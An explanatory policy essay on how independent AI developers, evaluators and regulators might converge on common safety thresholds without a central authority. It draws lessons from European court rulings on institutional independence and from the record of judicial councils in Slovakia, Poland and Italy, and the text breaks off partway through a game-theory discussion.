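# Coordinating AI safety standards among independent institutions without a central authority

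## The problem, the institutions and the meaning of independence

An AI safety standard is a stated practice or threshold that several organisations adopt and that others can use to check their conduct. It might specify which dangerous abilities a company tests for before releasing a model, how it runs the tests, or which results require it to add safeguards. Most countries have a central authority for aviation and for medicines, a body that can impose a standard on every organisation concerned and penalise those that depart from it. No such authority exists worldwide for the most capable AI systems. Companies, outside testers, government institutes and standards committees each decide for themselves. Convergence, the movement of separate bodies towards the same practice, comes about through imitation, agreement or pressure.

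It is useful for the institutions to be separate because a second tester who reasons independently may catch what the first one missed, and a regulator that takes no orders from industry can refuse what industry wants. Coordination therefore has to make their practices more alike while letting each institution reach its own judgements.

### One danger, three thresholds

Biological weapons show the difficulty of coordinating safety standards. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ask whether a model could help someone with modest training make a biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wording. Anthropic's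 lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's wording of September 2025 refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and also requires that the help produce additional expected harm at severe scale.

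All three thresholds describe roughly the same person attempting roughly the same thing, yet a model could meet one and not another. Anterola and colleagues make this point about cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google's depends on the harm likely to follow, so a single capability may meet the first but not the second. The biological thresholds differ in the same way.

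The tests differ too. Most frontier firms run proprietary biosecurity evaluations, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark for how models handle biological requests. The major laboratories do share one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, through an industry association, according to an Anthropic document quoted in *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks scores on such tests. Models taking the test are given laboratory scenarios and must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Each company still decides for itself which score is cause for concern and how much weight to give that score beside its private tests.

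The companies' published results are hard to compare. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. A month earlier OpenAI had treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. *BioTIER* reports that Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold and the company added precautionary safeguards to both models. An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether Google's models were less dangerous or its threshold was higher. Companies can also struggle to judge their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the CB-1 threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording of its policy.

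In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds. The published frameworks only partly support this. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's High level and Google's single level describe similar harm. But they also found that Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever setting a threshold, and that neither Google nor Anthropic had an equivalent to OpenAI's upper level, "Critical".

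Nobody can order the three companies to agree. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, they promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but each company chooses its own.

There are two main reasons to want a common standard. First, if developers measure the same thing in the same way, an outsider can check a claim and compare it with a competitor's. Second, a common standard could keep competition from weakening safeguards. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weaker or vaguer trigger, its rivals come under pressure to match it, because stricter safeguards slow them down and lose them customers. They argue from incentives and do not measure how often developers have given way. The companies accept the premise, however. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if other organisations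 provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard with a shared measurement procedure, which would leave any company free to be stricter.

Common standards bring their own dangers. One is capture, in which a body's decisions gradually shift away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees, those who fund it or those who appoint it. Another is a shared blind spot, a danger that several checks miss for the same reason, so adding checks gives little protection. There may also be a gap in accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. When many bodies contribute to a standard, each can blame the others if the standard fails.

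### Who the institutions are and what they can compel

Frontier developers hold the most direct power, though only over their own models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring, and announced that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test the model. It later released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it, chose the outside testers and decided to release the model, but it could not have required Anthropic or Google to do any of this.

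Outside evaluators test models that they did not build. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, picks out METR, a Berkeley research institute that specialises in testing whether models can replicate autonomously, and Apollo Research, a London company that looks for deceptive and scheming behaviour. Outside evaluators can decline an engagement and publish their findings as far as their agreements with developers allow, but they have no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

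The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a national body within the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers but cannot itself block a release. Other parts of the US government have stronger tools. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counts two occasions in the summer of 2026 when the government restricted or delayed access to frontier models: first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It used an export-control directive in the first case, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Such controls can halt a model within days, but they don't set a general standard for later models.

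The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier models, and it publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source evaluation platform. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share models with it before deployment. CEPA notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the legal power to fine providers of these models and restrict the models on the EU market. Its authority is limited to that market, so it cannot instruct the British institute to adopt a test or forbid a release in California.

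The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are formal standards bodies that publish joint technical standards, which bind a company only where a law or a contract requires them. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, draft standards at the European Commission's request. Once the European Commission has formally accepted one of these standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the part of the law that the standard covers. Companies may also show compliance in other ways.

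No institution on this list has authority over all the others. The heads of the three leading developers want to fill that gap in different ways. Axios reports that by July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum.

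### Independence from government and industry

Independence is an institution's freedom to reach its own decisions without instruction or pressure from governments, companies or other institutions. The definition covers only decisions, so an independent institution may consult others, use their data and agree with them.

European courts have worked out what independence means more carefully than anyone in AI policy, because they had to decide real disputes over it. One important ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2010). An EU directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Germany's federal states, the Länder, placed the authorities that supervised private companies under state scrutiny, which allowed a state government to influence the authorities' decisions or even cancel and replace those decisions.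 Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies they supervised, and that government scrutiny was merely the administration checking itself.

The Court rejected this. It reasoned that the independence of a public body ordinarily means acting freely, "without taking any instructions or being put under any pressure", and that the word "complete" excludes indirect influence as well as direct orders. The rule's purpose supported this reading, because the directive granted independence to make supervision effective and to protect the people affected by it, rather than to raise the officials' own status. The Court accepted that the German governments aimed only to keep the authorities within the law, but objected that the scrutinising officials answered to a government and might therefore be unable to act objectively. EDPS (2010), from the office of the EU's own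 data protection supervisor, welcomed the judgment and explained that a government may itself be an interested party. The same is true in AI, where a government may be a customer of the developers it regulates, or may want them to win a race against another country.

SCL's *The Independence Illusion*, a commentary published by a society for technology lawyers, objects that complete independence cannot be meant literally. If a judge slept through the closing arguments, we would expect somebody, probably the State, to intervene. By the Commission's own description, the German scrutiny checked whether the authorities acted rationally, lawfully and proportionately, which sounds like something a democracy needs. The objection has force against a literal reading, but the directive already answered part of it. Anyone with a complaint against an authority's decision could appeal to the courts, and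 each authority had to publish regular reports. Public court appeals hold an authority to account without letting a ministry do the authority's job by quietly substituting its own decisions. The same article that demanded the national authorities' independence also obliged them to cooperate and exchange useful information.

### Independence from one's peers

An institution can be free of government and industry and still yield to pressure from its peers. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg calls freedom from such peer pressure internal independence. Its central statement of the idea is in *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009), which says judges must be free from "directives or pressures from the fellow judges" and from the presidents who administer their courts. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg instead uses "internal" for impartiality between the parties and treats pressure from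 colleagues as part of the external aspect of independence. The Strasbourg usage suits institutions that deal with one another as equals. Applied to them, external independence is freedom from government and industry, and internal independence is freedom from one's peers.

Sillen (2019), in *The concept of 'internal judicial independence' in the case law*, condenses the Strasbourg judgments into one rule. Internal judicial independence is breached when a colleague who can exert pressure on a judge tries to influence the decision in a particular case. General management does not count as a breach, since any supervision of judges carries some risk to their independence and no system could remove that risk entirely.

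In *Daktaras v. Lithuania*, the president of the Supreme Court's criminal division petitioned the court to overturn an appeal ruling, then chose the three judges who would hear the petition and the one who would report on it. The judges granted the petition. The government argued that the president had only organisational functions in law, and cited eleven decisions in which the Supreme Court had turned down petitions from its presidents. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because the president had taken a side in this case and had also picked the panel.

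External pressure can lead to internal pressure. In *Agrokompleks v. Ukraine*, senior politicians, including Ukraine's President and Prime Minister, wrote to a court's president about a mostly state-owned company's large debt. The court's president told two deputies to review the latest ruling, and the court reversed itself. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of both external and internal independence. Where institutions depend on each other's good opinion, an outsider needs to pressure only one of them to influence the others.

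### On paper and in practice

Formal rules are a poor guide to how much freedom a body has, since they can suggest too much or too little. The principle of internal independence comes from a Croatian case in which the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of it. *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jebens Joined by Judge Spielmann* (Jebens, 2009) records that the majority saw a violation only in the length of the proceedings. The dissenters agreed with the majority on the principle but thought that relationships inside the local court gave good reason to doubt its impartiality. In a later case, *Tadić v. Croatia*, the applicant complained about the involvement of the Supreme Court's president in the trial. The European Court again found no violation, since the president had "very little real influence" over the other judges (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Croatia*,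 2023).

*Hann-Invest* (2024), also from Croatia, involved the opposite error, a power that appears nowhere in the rules. A panel's decision became final only after a "registrations judge", who had not sat on the case, had registered it. The legislation gave that judge no power to review the decision's content, but the Court of Justice of the European Union found that in practice the judge could refuse to register the decision and send it back. If the panel kept to its decision, the registrations judge could ask for a meeting of all the judges in the section, who then adopted a "legal position" that bound the panel. The parties did not know about the meeting and could not present arguments to it.

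Croatia wanted its judges to decide similar cases alike, the kind of consistency that anyone coordinating independent institutions wants. The Court accepted that consistency serves legal certainty but ruled that EU law forbids both the veto and the binding meeting.

### Sharing a rule and sharing a verdict

*Hann-Invest* suggests a distinction between sharing a rule and sharing a verdict that also applies to AI. Institutions share a rule when they adopt the same general standard before a case arises and each applies it to the facts for itself. They share a verdict when someone else's conclusion about a particular case settles what they may conclude. Institutions can share a rule and remain independent, but if they share a verdict, the second institution no longer provides the second opinion that made it worth having.

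The wording of an instruction does not show which of the two it is. The Croatian legal positions worked as verdicts, even though they were more or less abstract and the section meeting never formally decided a case. The meeting interpreted the law with a specific case in view, after the panel had deliberated, and most of those present had not sat on the panel. The Court said it would allow a judge from outside the panel to refer a case to a larger panel, provided that the original panel has not yet deliberated, the law states clearly when a referral may happen, and the parties can take part in the new hearing.

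A judge who follows precedent is applying a shared rule. The judge accepts the rule from earlier courts, but hears the evidence, decides whether the facts are alike and gives reasons, and a higher court can correct the result on an open appeal. This depends on the judge being the one who reads the precedents, because when precedents conflict, whoever chooses between them decides the case. In one of the Croatian cases, the registrations judge found that the panel's decision agreed with one earlier ruling and conflicted with two others, and favoured one of the two approaches.

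A regulator that adopts a common test is in a similar position, and the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues shows where its judgement would remain. For each type of attack the model calculates

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The contribution of AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. A multiplier then adjusts for how the developer releases the model: public access through a programming interface counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights, which anyone can copy and modify, possibly as more.

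In the model, public access adds about $68 billion a year in harm. If defenders using AI cancelled out three quarters of the added harm from the most common kinds of attack, about $31 billion would remain. Both figures are far above the $1 billion reference point, which comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in Californian and New York law, so regulators using the formula would probably agree that public access exceeds it. Where a developer admits only vetted users, whether the harm exceeds $1 billion depends on uncertain inputs. The baseline for worldwide cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar estimate of harm scales with it. The release multipliers are the authors' own estimates. Two regulators using this test could therefore disagree in good faith, and any agreement between them could simply result from copying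 the same guess.

Even that much is not yet possible in biology. The same method splits an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the probabilities of getting through each. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no data for estimating these probabilities, and the delivery stage has no AI-specific test. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a floor. Regulators could adopt common wording or common questions on biological risk, but each would still have to interpret the answers independently.

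Regulators that use a common test share a rule, as long as each one examines the evidence and remains free to set a stricter standard. If a regulator accepts another body's result without examining it, the two share a verdict. The regulator may have good reason to do this. Under mutual recognition, for example, regulators agree to accept each other's findings without making the underlying rules identical.

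The distinction is less helpful for an evaluator whose access depends on the company it evaluates. Such an evaluator may choose its own methods and write its own conclusions, and so share neither rules nor verdicts with the developer. Yet the developer decides whether to invite it again, and often how to present its findings publicly. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published with the model's release, reports that testing by METR "was consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion. The statement may be fair, but Anthropic selected it. An agreement about rules cannot fix this weakness in the evaluator's external independence.

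How serious this weakness is depends on which court one follows. Under *Commission v Germany*, the mere possibility of influence is enough to compromise independence, so an evaluator that a company can shut out is not fully independent, however honest its staff. *Tadić* points towards the influence the company actually has. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on access by agreement, but on that approach its record counts in its favour. CEPA reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that OpenAI fixed before release, and that it published a warning about Claude Mythos within a week of receiving access. But the institute has public funding and national security information that developers lack, which gives them a reason to keep inviting it. A small non-profit evaluator has less to bargain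 with, and a developer that disliked its last report can leave it out of the next round without giving a reason.

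## Judicial councils and what they show

Judges faced this kind of dependence long before AI evaluators did. A government that appoints, promotes or disciplines judges can reward those who please it without intervening in their cases. Many countries have tried to remove that influence by giving these powers to a judicial council, a body that handles judges' appointment, promotion, discipline or administration but does not decide their cases. Garoupa and Ginsburg (2008), in *Guarding the Guardians*, estimated that more than 60 percent of countries had some form of council, up from 10 percent thirty years earlier. These councils provide a long record of attempts to protect judges' independence while keeping them accountable.

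### What a council does and who sits on it

France created its High Council of the Judiciary in 1946. Italy's council of 1958 was the first to shield a whole judiciary from political control, and Spain and Portugal set up their own after their dictatorships fell in the 1970s. The World Bank and other donors later made councils part of their standard package for legal reform. According to JUDI-ARCH, a research project on judicial self-government, the councils' founders wanted to make judges more independent and keep politicians away from them, and also hoped for more efficient courts and greater public confidence. They believed judges best understood what courts needed.

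The weakest councils only manage budgets, buildings and daily operations. Others also select judges, and the strongest control promotion, discipline and removal as well. Garoupa and Ginsburg consider the powers over careers more important because they change what a judge stands to gain or lose, although managing budgets can have the same effect if money goes to favoured judges.

Most councils include judges, political appointees and lawyers, and some add lay members. In some countries judges elect colleagues to the council, while in others the supreme court sends its own members. After a 2002 reform, Italy's council had sixteen judges and prosecutors alongside eight lawyers or law professors appointed by Parliament. The Judicial Appointments Commission for England and Wales had seven judges and magistrates, two lawyers and six lay people, including the chair.

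Garoupa and Ginsburg point out that judges can dominate a judicial council even when they hold a minority of its seats, because the other members depend on the judiciary for information and on judges for expertise. Judges also return to the courts when their terms end, so they have a stronger reason than anyone else on the council to defend judicial interests.

Only some European democracies govern their courts through judicial councils. *The Politics of Implementation of the Judicial Council Model in Europe* (Castillo Ortiz, 2019) sorts 29 liberal democracies by who governs their courts. Eleven had a judicial council with at least some power over judges' careers. Another eleven had a courts service, a body that manages the courts but has little or no say over careers. In four, including Germany and Austria, the Ministry of Justice held most of the powers, and the remaining three had mixed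 arrangements.

### Balancing independence and accountability

Garoupa and Ginsburg explain judicial councils as an attempt to balance two dangers. Nobody outside can correct judges who run their own affairs entirely, but judges whose careers are controlled by politicians have a reason to consider the politicians' wishes when they decide cases. A council stands between the two groups, and its membership and powers reflect whichever danger worried the country more when the council was designed. Garoupa and Ginsburg do not think that one balance suits every country.

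They also expect the balance to shift over time. Where politicians control a weak judiciary, reformers push for independence. Independent judges then attract larger disputes, including political ones, and their growing influence brings demands for accountability. If judges come to answer to a small group of politicians, the judiciary may become weak and dependent again. No country has to complete this cycle, but Italy went through part of it. Its judges gained extensive independence and then investigated politicians and businessmen in the corruption cases of 1992 to 1997. A 2002 reform gave Parliament more influence over the council.

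Garoupa and Ginsburg classify councils by combining their powers with their membership. The table gives their examples.

| Powers | Supreme court judges dominate | Lower court judges dominate | Non-judges dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment, promotion, discipline and removal | Japan, Mexico, Thailand | Italy, France | Ecuador, Barbados, Singapore |
| Appointment only | Bangladesh | Belgium | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Netherlands, Germany |
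| Housekeeping only | Panama | Brazil, Hungary | Paraguay |

A strong council controlled by supreme court judges reinforces the existing judicial hierarchy. One controlled by lower court judges weakens that hierarchy but may cause rivalry between groups of judges, who often organise into associations or unions. The authors call a strong council politicised when non-judges control it. These categories are rough, as France's council is listed among those dominated by judges even though judges held slightly under half of its seats in the authors' data.

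### Do councils improve courts?

To test whether any of this matters, Garoupa and Ginsburg collected data on councils in 121 countries. They scored each council's powers from 1, for housekeeping, to 3, for a role in both appointments and discipline or promotion, and recorded the share of judges among its members. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how two things vary together while holding other differences constant, to compare these features with four measures of how well courts work:

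- the World Bank's rule of law index;
- an index of independence in practice, which draws on such facts as whether judges have lost their posts and whether governments have ignored rulings;
- a score for independence based on the US State Department's human rights reports;
- a measure of judicial quality and formalism from a comparative study of courts.

After controlling for national income and whether a country had a common law system, the study found no statistically significant relation between any of the four measures and either a larger share of judges on a council or stronger council powers. The estimated effect of strong powers on the index of independence in practice was 0.00.

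On the index of independence in practice, countries with the strongest councils had a simple average of 0.50, against 0.51 for those in the middle group. The score based on State Department reports could easily lead to a different conclusion, since the averages there were 0.67 and 0.55. But the officials who wrote the reports may have given a country credit just for having a council.

Garoupa and Ginsburg also looked at countries that appeared to have adopted a council after 1996. By 2005 the rule of law rating had fallen in 39 of them and risen in 27. Councils may not have caused the declines, since a country may create one because its courts are already in trouble. Garoupa and Ginsburg lacked the data to model why countries adopt councils. For their main test, they knew both the powers and the membership of only 74 councils, and they had scores for independence in practice for only 46 of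 the councils whose powers they had rated. They also rated Hungary's council as a housekeeping body, whereas other scholars describe it as a strong one. Errors like that make a real effect harder to detect. The test does not support the claim that councils improve courts, but it cannot rule out a benefit under particular conditions.

*Institutions of Independence?* (Vallbé, 2026) looked for those conditions in 47 European and neighbouring countries between 1945 and 2025. The outcome was executive compliance, measured by country experts' ratings of how often governments carried out court rulings even when they disagreed with them. Stronger council powers went with lower compliance where politicians controlled the council and with higher compliance where judges held a majority. A judicial majority was associated with better compliance only in countries with free media, where the public could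 see a government defying a court. After controlling for media freedom and fair elections, which both had large positive associations with compliance, having a council at all went with lower compliance on average.

Vallbé presents these results as associations because governments design councils with their own interests in mind. Compliance is also different from independence. Some dictatorships score well on compliance because they control the judges and so have no reason to disobey them. The measure also covers only how governments treat courts, not how judges on a council treat other judges.

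### A model written by judges

That last problem is central to *Global Solutions, Local Damages* (Bobek and Kosař, 2014), a critique of the judicial councils that European institutions promoted in Central and Eastern Europe. No single document sets out the model, so Bobek and Kosař pieced it together from papers by bodies linked to the European Union and the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. Under this model, a council should have constitutional status, and judges chosen by their peers should fill at least half of its seats. It should make decisions rather than give advice, and its decisions should cover every stage of a judge's career. Its chair should be the head of the highest court or a neutral head of state.

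Judges wrote most of these standards. The Consultative Council of European Judges consists only of judges, and judges have a majority in the European network of national councils. Bobek and Kosař argue that this explains what the model includes and omits. It strongly protects against ministers and parliaments, but it doesn't limit how many court presidents may sit on a council or require that ordinary judges have a voice. Nor does it protect individual judges from judicial leaders who use the council to control careers.

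During EU enlargement, the European Commission pressed candidate countries to adopt the judicial council model. Slovakia did so in 2002. Latvia resisted until 2010, and the Commission more or less required Romania and Bulgaria to adopt the model unchanged. In Bobek and Kosař's view, the timing made matters worse because the senior judges who took charge of the new councils had often built their careers under communism.

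Slovakia is the main example. Its judicial council had eighteen members, and the president of the Supreme Court chaired it. Judges elected eight of the members, but politicians also appointed judges to the seats they controlled, and by the council's second term sixteen of the eighteen members were judges. In 2009 Štefan Harabin went from justice minister to president of the Supreme Court, which also made him chair of the council. As minister, he had carried through laws that gave the council budgetary and inspection powers, and according to one outside report he had pressed for his preferred candidates to win seats on it.

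Bobek and Kosař draw on press accounts and outside reports for what followed. Harabin brought twelve disciplinary motions against Supreme Court judges in 2009 and 2010. He changed the schedule for assigning cases up to twenty-five times in a year, and judges who opposed him reportedly received about sixty more cases than other judges. One Supreme Court judge said that annual bonuses ranged from fifty euros for critics to tens of thousands for allies. None of this required anyone to tell a judge how to rule. In a 2011 poll, 54 percent of the judges surveyed said they did not trust the Supreme Court.

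The poll cannot show how much of the distrust the council caused. Slovak courts already had a poor reputation when the council started work in 2002. In a poll that year, 60 percent of people thought corruption was widespread in courts and prosecutors' offices. Bobek and Kosař call their account of Slovakia a snapshot. Their comparison with the Czech Republic is more telling, because the two countries shared a legal system until 1993. The Czechs never created a council, and European institutions criticised them for it. The Czech ministry gradually came to share its powers with court presidents, so each side could check the other. In Slovakia, whoever controlled the council also chose new judges and disciplined existing ones, and could use both powers to stay in control.

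Kosař (2018), in *Beyond Judicial Councils*, later widened the comparison by treating a council as only one part of a network that also includes appointment commissions, promotion committees, disciplinary panels and court presidents. Court presidents were the only judges on Ireland's appointments board, while in the Netherlands the government and several judicial bodies divided the powers over careers and the council held none of them. Kosař finds that the effects of these arrangements vary as much as their forms, and that self-government can create new routes for political influence. *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth-Branch Institutions* (Kosař, Šipulová and Kadlec, 2024) argues that a council is safest when it is separate from the courts as well as from government and parliament, because judges can use it for their own interests just as politicians can.

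### Two ways to lose a council

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges and has a duty to uphold their independence. The judiciary used to choose most of its members. The Law and Justice party, which came to power in 2015, changed this with a law that took effect in 2018. Notes from Poland (2021) reports that the law let parliament name 15 of the 25 members, when political appointees already held most of the other seats. The law changed only who chose the members, and the council kept its name and formal powers.

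Vallbé uses Poland to illustrate how a strong judicial council can serve a government. Promotion came to depend more on political approval, and the government gained more influence over disciplinary proceedings and court leadership. Courts still decided routine cases, and the authorities carried out many of the rulings, but judges could expect defiance or retaliation in politically important cases. This was enough to change judges' incentives, so the government did not need to replace the judges or instruct them.

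Italy's council had the opposite problem. Judges and prosecutors elected two thirds of its members, so no parliamentary majority could take it over. But the candidates came from *correnti*, organised factions within the magistrates' association, and these factions bargained over posts. In May 2019 investigators secretly recorded Luca Palamara, a former council member who had also led the association, meeting five serving members of the council and two politicians in a Rome hotel. They discussed who should become chief prosecutor of Rome, whose office was seeking to put one of the two politicians on trial. The five members resigned, and in 2020 the council's disciplinary section expelled Palamara from the judiciary.

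Bobek and Kosař had noted earlier complaints that the Italian council protected the profession's interests and did too little to hold judges accountable. But they thought Italy safer than the countries that copied its model, because its judges rose by seniority, which left the council's leaders little chance to reward allies. The 2019 affair involved extensive bargaining over a post that was not filled by seniority.

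Garoupa and Ginsburg reject the view that judges should always form the majority of a judicial council, and the Polish and Italian cases support them. Each council controlled valuable appointments, which made it worth taking over. The usual remedy for what happened in Poland is to let judges elect most of the council, as Italy's judges already did. This kept politicians from controlling the Italian council, but it also let the factions gain influence over it.

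### A network of councils

A judicial council is a central body. It can deny a judge a promotion or start disciplinary proceedings, so judges who follow its standards may just be obeying it. Coordination between the councils of different countries is more like coordination between independent AI institutions, because no council can command another.

The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) dates from 2004, and Poland's council was a founding member. By 2018 it had 24 member councils from 20 EU countries, according to TVN24's *The ENCJ suspends the membership of the new Polish Judiciary Council*. The network publishes common standards, including much of the model that Bobek and Kosař criticise, and has political and financial support from the European Commission. It cannot appoint or discipline judges or change national laws, but it requires its members to be independent of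 the executive and the legislature and to ensure that judges can deliver justice independently.

The Polish reform tested that condition. In June 2018 the network sent a delegation to Poland (ENCJ, 2018). This was a form of peer review, in which an institution's equals examine it and can report and recommend but not command. The delegation's concerns remained, and on 17 September the general assembly met in Bucharest, heard the Polish council's case and suspended the council. Only the Polish council voted against, according to a later position paper by the network's board. The suspension removed the council's voting rights and excluded it from the network's activities.

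A member of the Polish council proposed resigning from the network, but the motion failed by 9 votes to 7, as TVN24 reported. The council evidently still valued membership after it had been suspended and lost its vote, but not enough to change its conduct. The International Association of Judges' *ENCJ Votes to Expel Polish Council for the Judiciary (KRS)* (2021) reproduces the network's statement that the situation had deteriorated further. The board proposed expulsion in May 2020 but had to wait for the pandemic to ease, according to ENCJ (2021). On 28 October 2021 the assembly in Vilnius expelled the Polish council by 86 votes to 6, the first time it had expelled a member.

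The network expelled the Polish council nearly four years after the Polish law, and the council kept its legal power to nominate judges. The European Court of Justice had stronger powers. eucrim's *Poland* (2021), a chronicle of rule-of-law disputes, records that in April 2020 the Court ordered Poland to suspend parts of its new disciplinary system for judges, and that in July 2021 it ruled the system incompatible with EU law. The network could only withdraw its own recognition, but this still had some value because other councils and foreign courts could no longer take the Polish council's membership as a sign of its independence.

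The network also kept to the distinction between a shared rule and a shared verdict. It applied a condition that members had accepted in advance, looked at the evidence, and let the Polish council answer, but did not tell the council which judges to nominate. The rule's weakness is that it mentions the executive and the legislature but not the leaders of the judiciary, so a council that a powerful court president used against his critics could satisfy it.

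The network's standards had much less influence on countries that were free to ignore them. Bobek and Kosař write that in the older EU member states, where the recommendations were only recommendations, "no one cared much". Judges were in a minority on the French, Dutch and Portuguese councils, and in Spain judges did not choose their own representatives. Castillo Ortiz reaches a compatible result by another method. He finds that countries created councils when they adopted new constitutions after authoritarian rule and either belonged to the French and Italian legal tradition or were under pressure to meet European expectations. The standards influenced candidate countries because the European Commission backed them and could delay EU membership.

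### From courts to AI

Applying this history to AI depends on three premises, which are not equally strong. The first is that a body of peers can set standards without deciding cases. The second is that staying out of cases protects its members' independence. The third is that AI developers and regulators resemble courts in the respects that matter. If all three are true, a body of peers could set AI safety standards and leave each developer and regulator free to make its own judgments.

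The European network supports the claim that peers can set standards without deciding cases, but national councils support it less well. Harabin decided none of his critics' cases, but he could use their workload, pay and discipline to punish them for decisions he disliked. The important difference is whether the standard-setting body also controls something its members need. In AI this could be access to models, research funding or accreditation as an evaluator. A body that wrote testing standards and also decided which evaluators could work would have the kind of power the Slovak council had.

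The evidence that such a body protects independence is weaker still. Garoupa and Ginsburg found no general benefit from councils, and Vallbé found one only under certain conditions. The European network could not protect Poland's council from the Polish government, and once politicians had taken the council over, it could not protect judges. At most, the record suggests that a network of peers can coordinate its members without reducing their independence, provided it holds no power over their work. Protecting them from a determined outsider takes more, such as a court with binding authority.

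The comparison with courts is weakest for frontier developers. Courts do not compete for revenue, so a strict judge faces none of the commercial pressure that Anterola and colleagues describe among developers. Judges also decide disputes between other people and must step aside when they have a stake in the case, whereas a developer that applies its safety framework to its own model is judging its own product.

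Councils also rest on public law. The constitution described the council in 93 of the 121 countries in Garoupa and Ginsburg's data. On the State Department measure of judicial independence, these countries averaged 0.47, while countries where the council rested only on ordinary legislation averaged 0.16. The second group also scored lower on the index of independence in practice, but that difference was not statistically significant. A country that already respects its judges may be more willing to protect them in its constitution, so the gap may not be due to the legal footing. Vallbé found no association between constitutional status alone and compliance. Even so, a council with a basis in law has duties that its members cannot drop at will. The members of a voluntary association of AI developers can leave it, stop paying for it or rewrite its rules. Poland's council remained a public body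 with legal obligations after the network expelled it, but a developer expelled from an association might have no obligation to keep following the standard.

Regulators and government institutes fit the comparison better because they do not sell models, and many have powers and duties set by law. They can still be pressured by their own governments and by the developers whose models they test. But a network of them could borrow a good deal from the European councils, including a written condition of membership, visits by peers, a hearing before any sanction, and suspension before expulsion. The condition would have to cover pressure from companies and fellow regulators as well as from governments. Otherwise the network would have no grounds to act against an institute that a developer had won over.

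## How separate bodies reach a common practice

A network of equals can write a standard and hear a member's defence, but its members still need a reason to comply. That reason depends on what each member gains by complying and what it expects the others to do. A member may be willing to comply if it is sure the others will, but if it would still gain more by cheating, reassurance will not help.

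### Four routes

The simplest way for separate bodies to converge is imitation, in which one body copies another's practice and neither promises anything. A developer might copy a rival's biological test because the test is good, or because the press praised the rival for using it. Imitation is quick and easy, but the copier can drop the practice at any time and may adopt its flaws without examining them.

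Harmonisation means making the rules the same, usually by agreeing on a common text. The European Union did this with the data protection directive at issue in *Commission v Germany*. Each national authority still decides its own cases, so authorities can reach different decisions under the same rule.

Under mutual recognition, institutions keep their own rules but accept each other's findings, as some drug regulators do with factory inspections. This avoids duplicated work, but an institution that accepts a finding has to trust the other's competence as well as its honesty.

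In a binding agreement, the parties promise specific conduct, such as following a common text or accepting findings, and agree to a penalty if they break the promise. A penalty takes work to arrange and someone has to impose it, so it matters whether the parties need one.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how separate bodies reach a common practice. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that slows their releases. The table gives the value of each outcome to each developer in two situations.

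| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 4 each | 3 each |
| Neither adopts | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one adopts | 0 for the adopter, 3 for the other | 0 for the adopter, 5 for the other |

In both games the developers do better if both adopt than if neither does, and a lone adopter does worst of all. The games differ in what a developer gains by holding back while its rival adopts.

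### When developers need only reassurance

In the assurance game, a developer whose rival adopts the safeguard prefers to adopt it too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If the rival holds back, the developer prefers to hold back as well, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. Two developers can therefore end up both adopting the safeguard or both holding back, and in either case neither will want to change alone.

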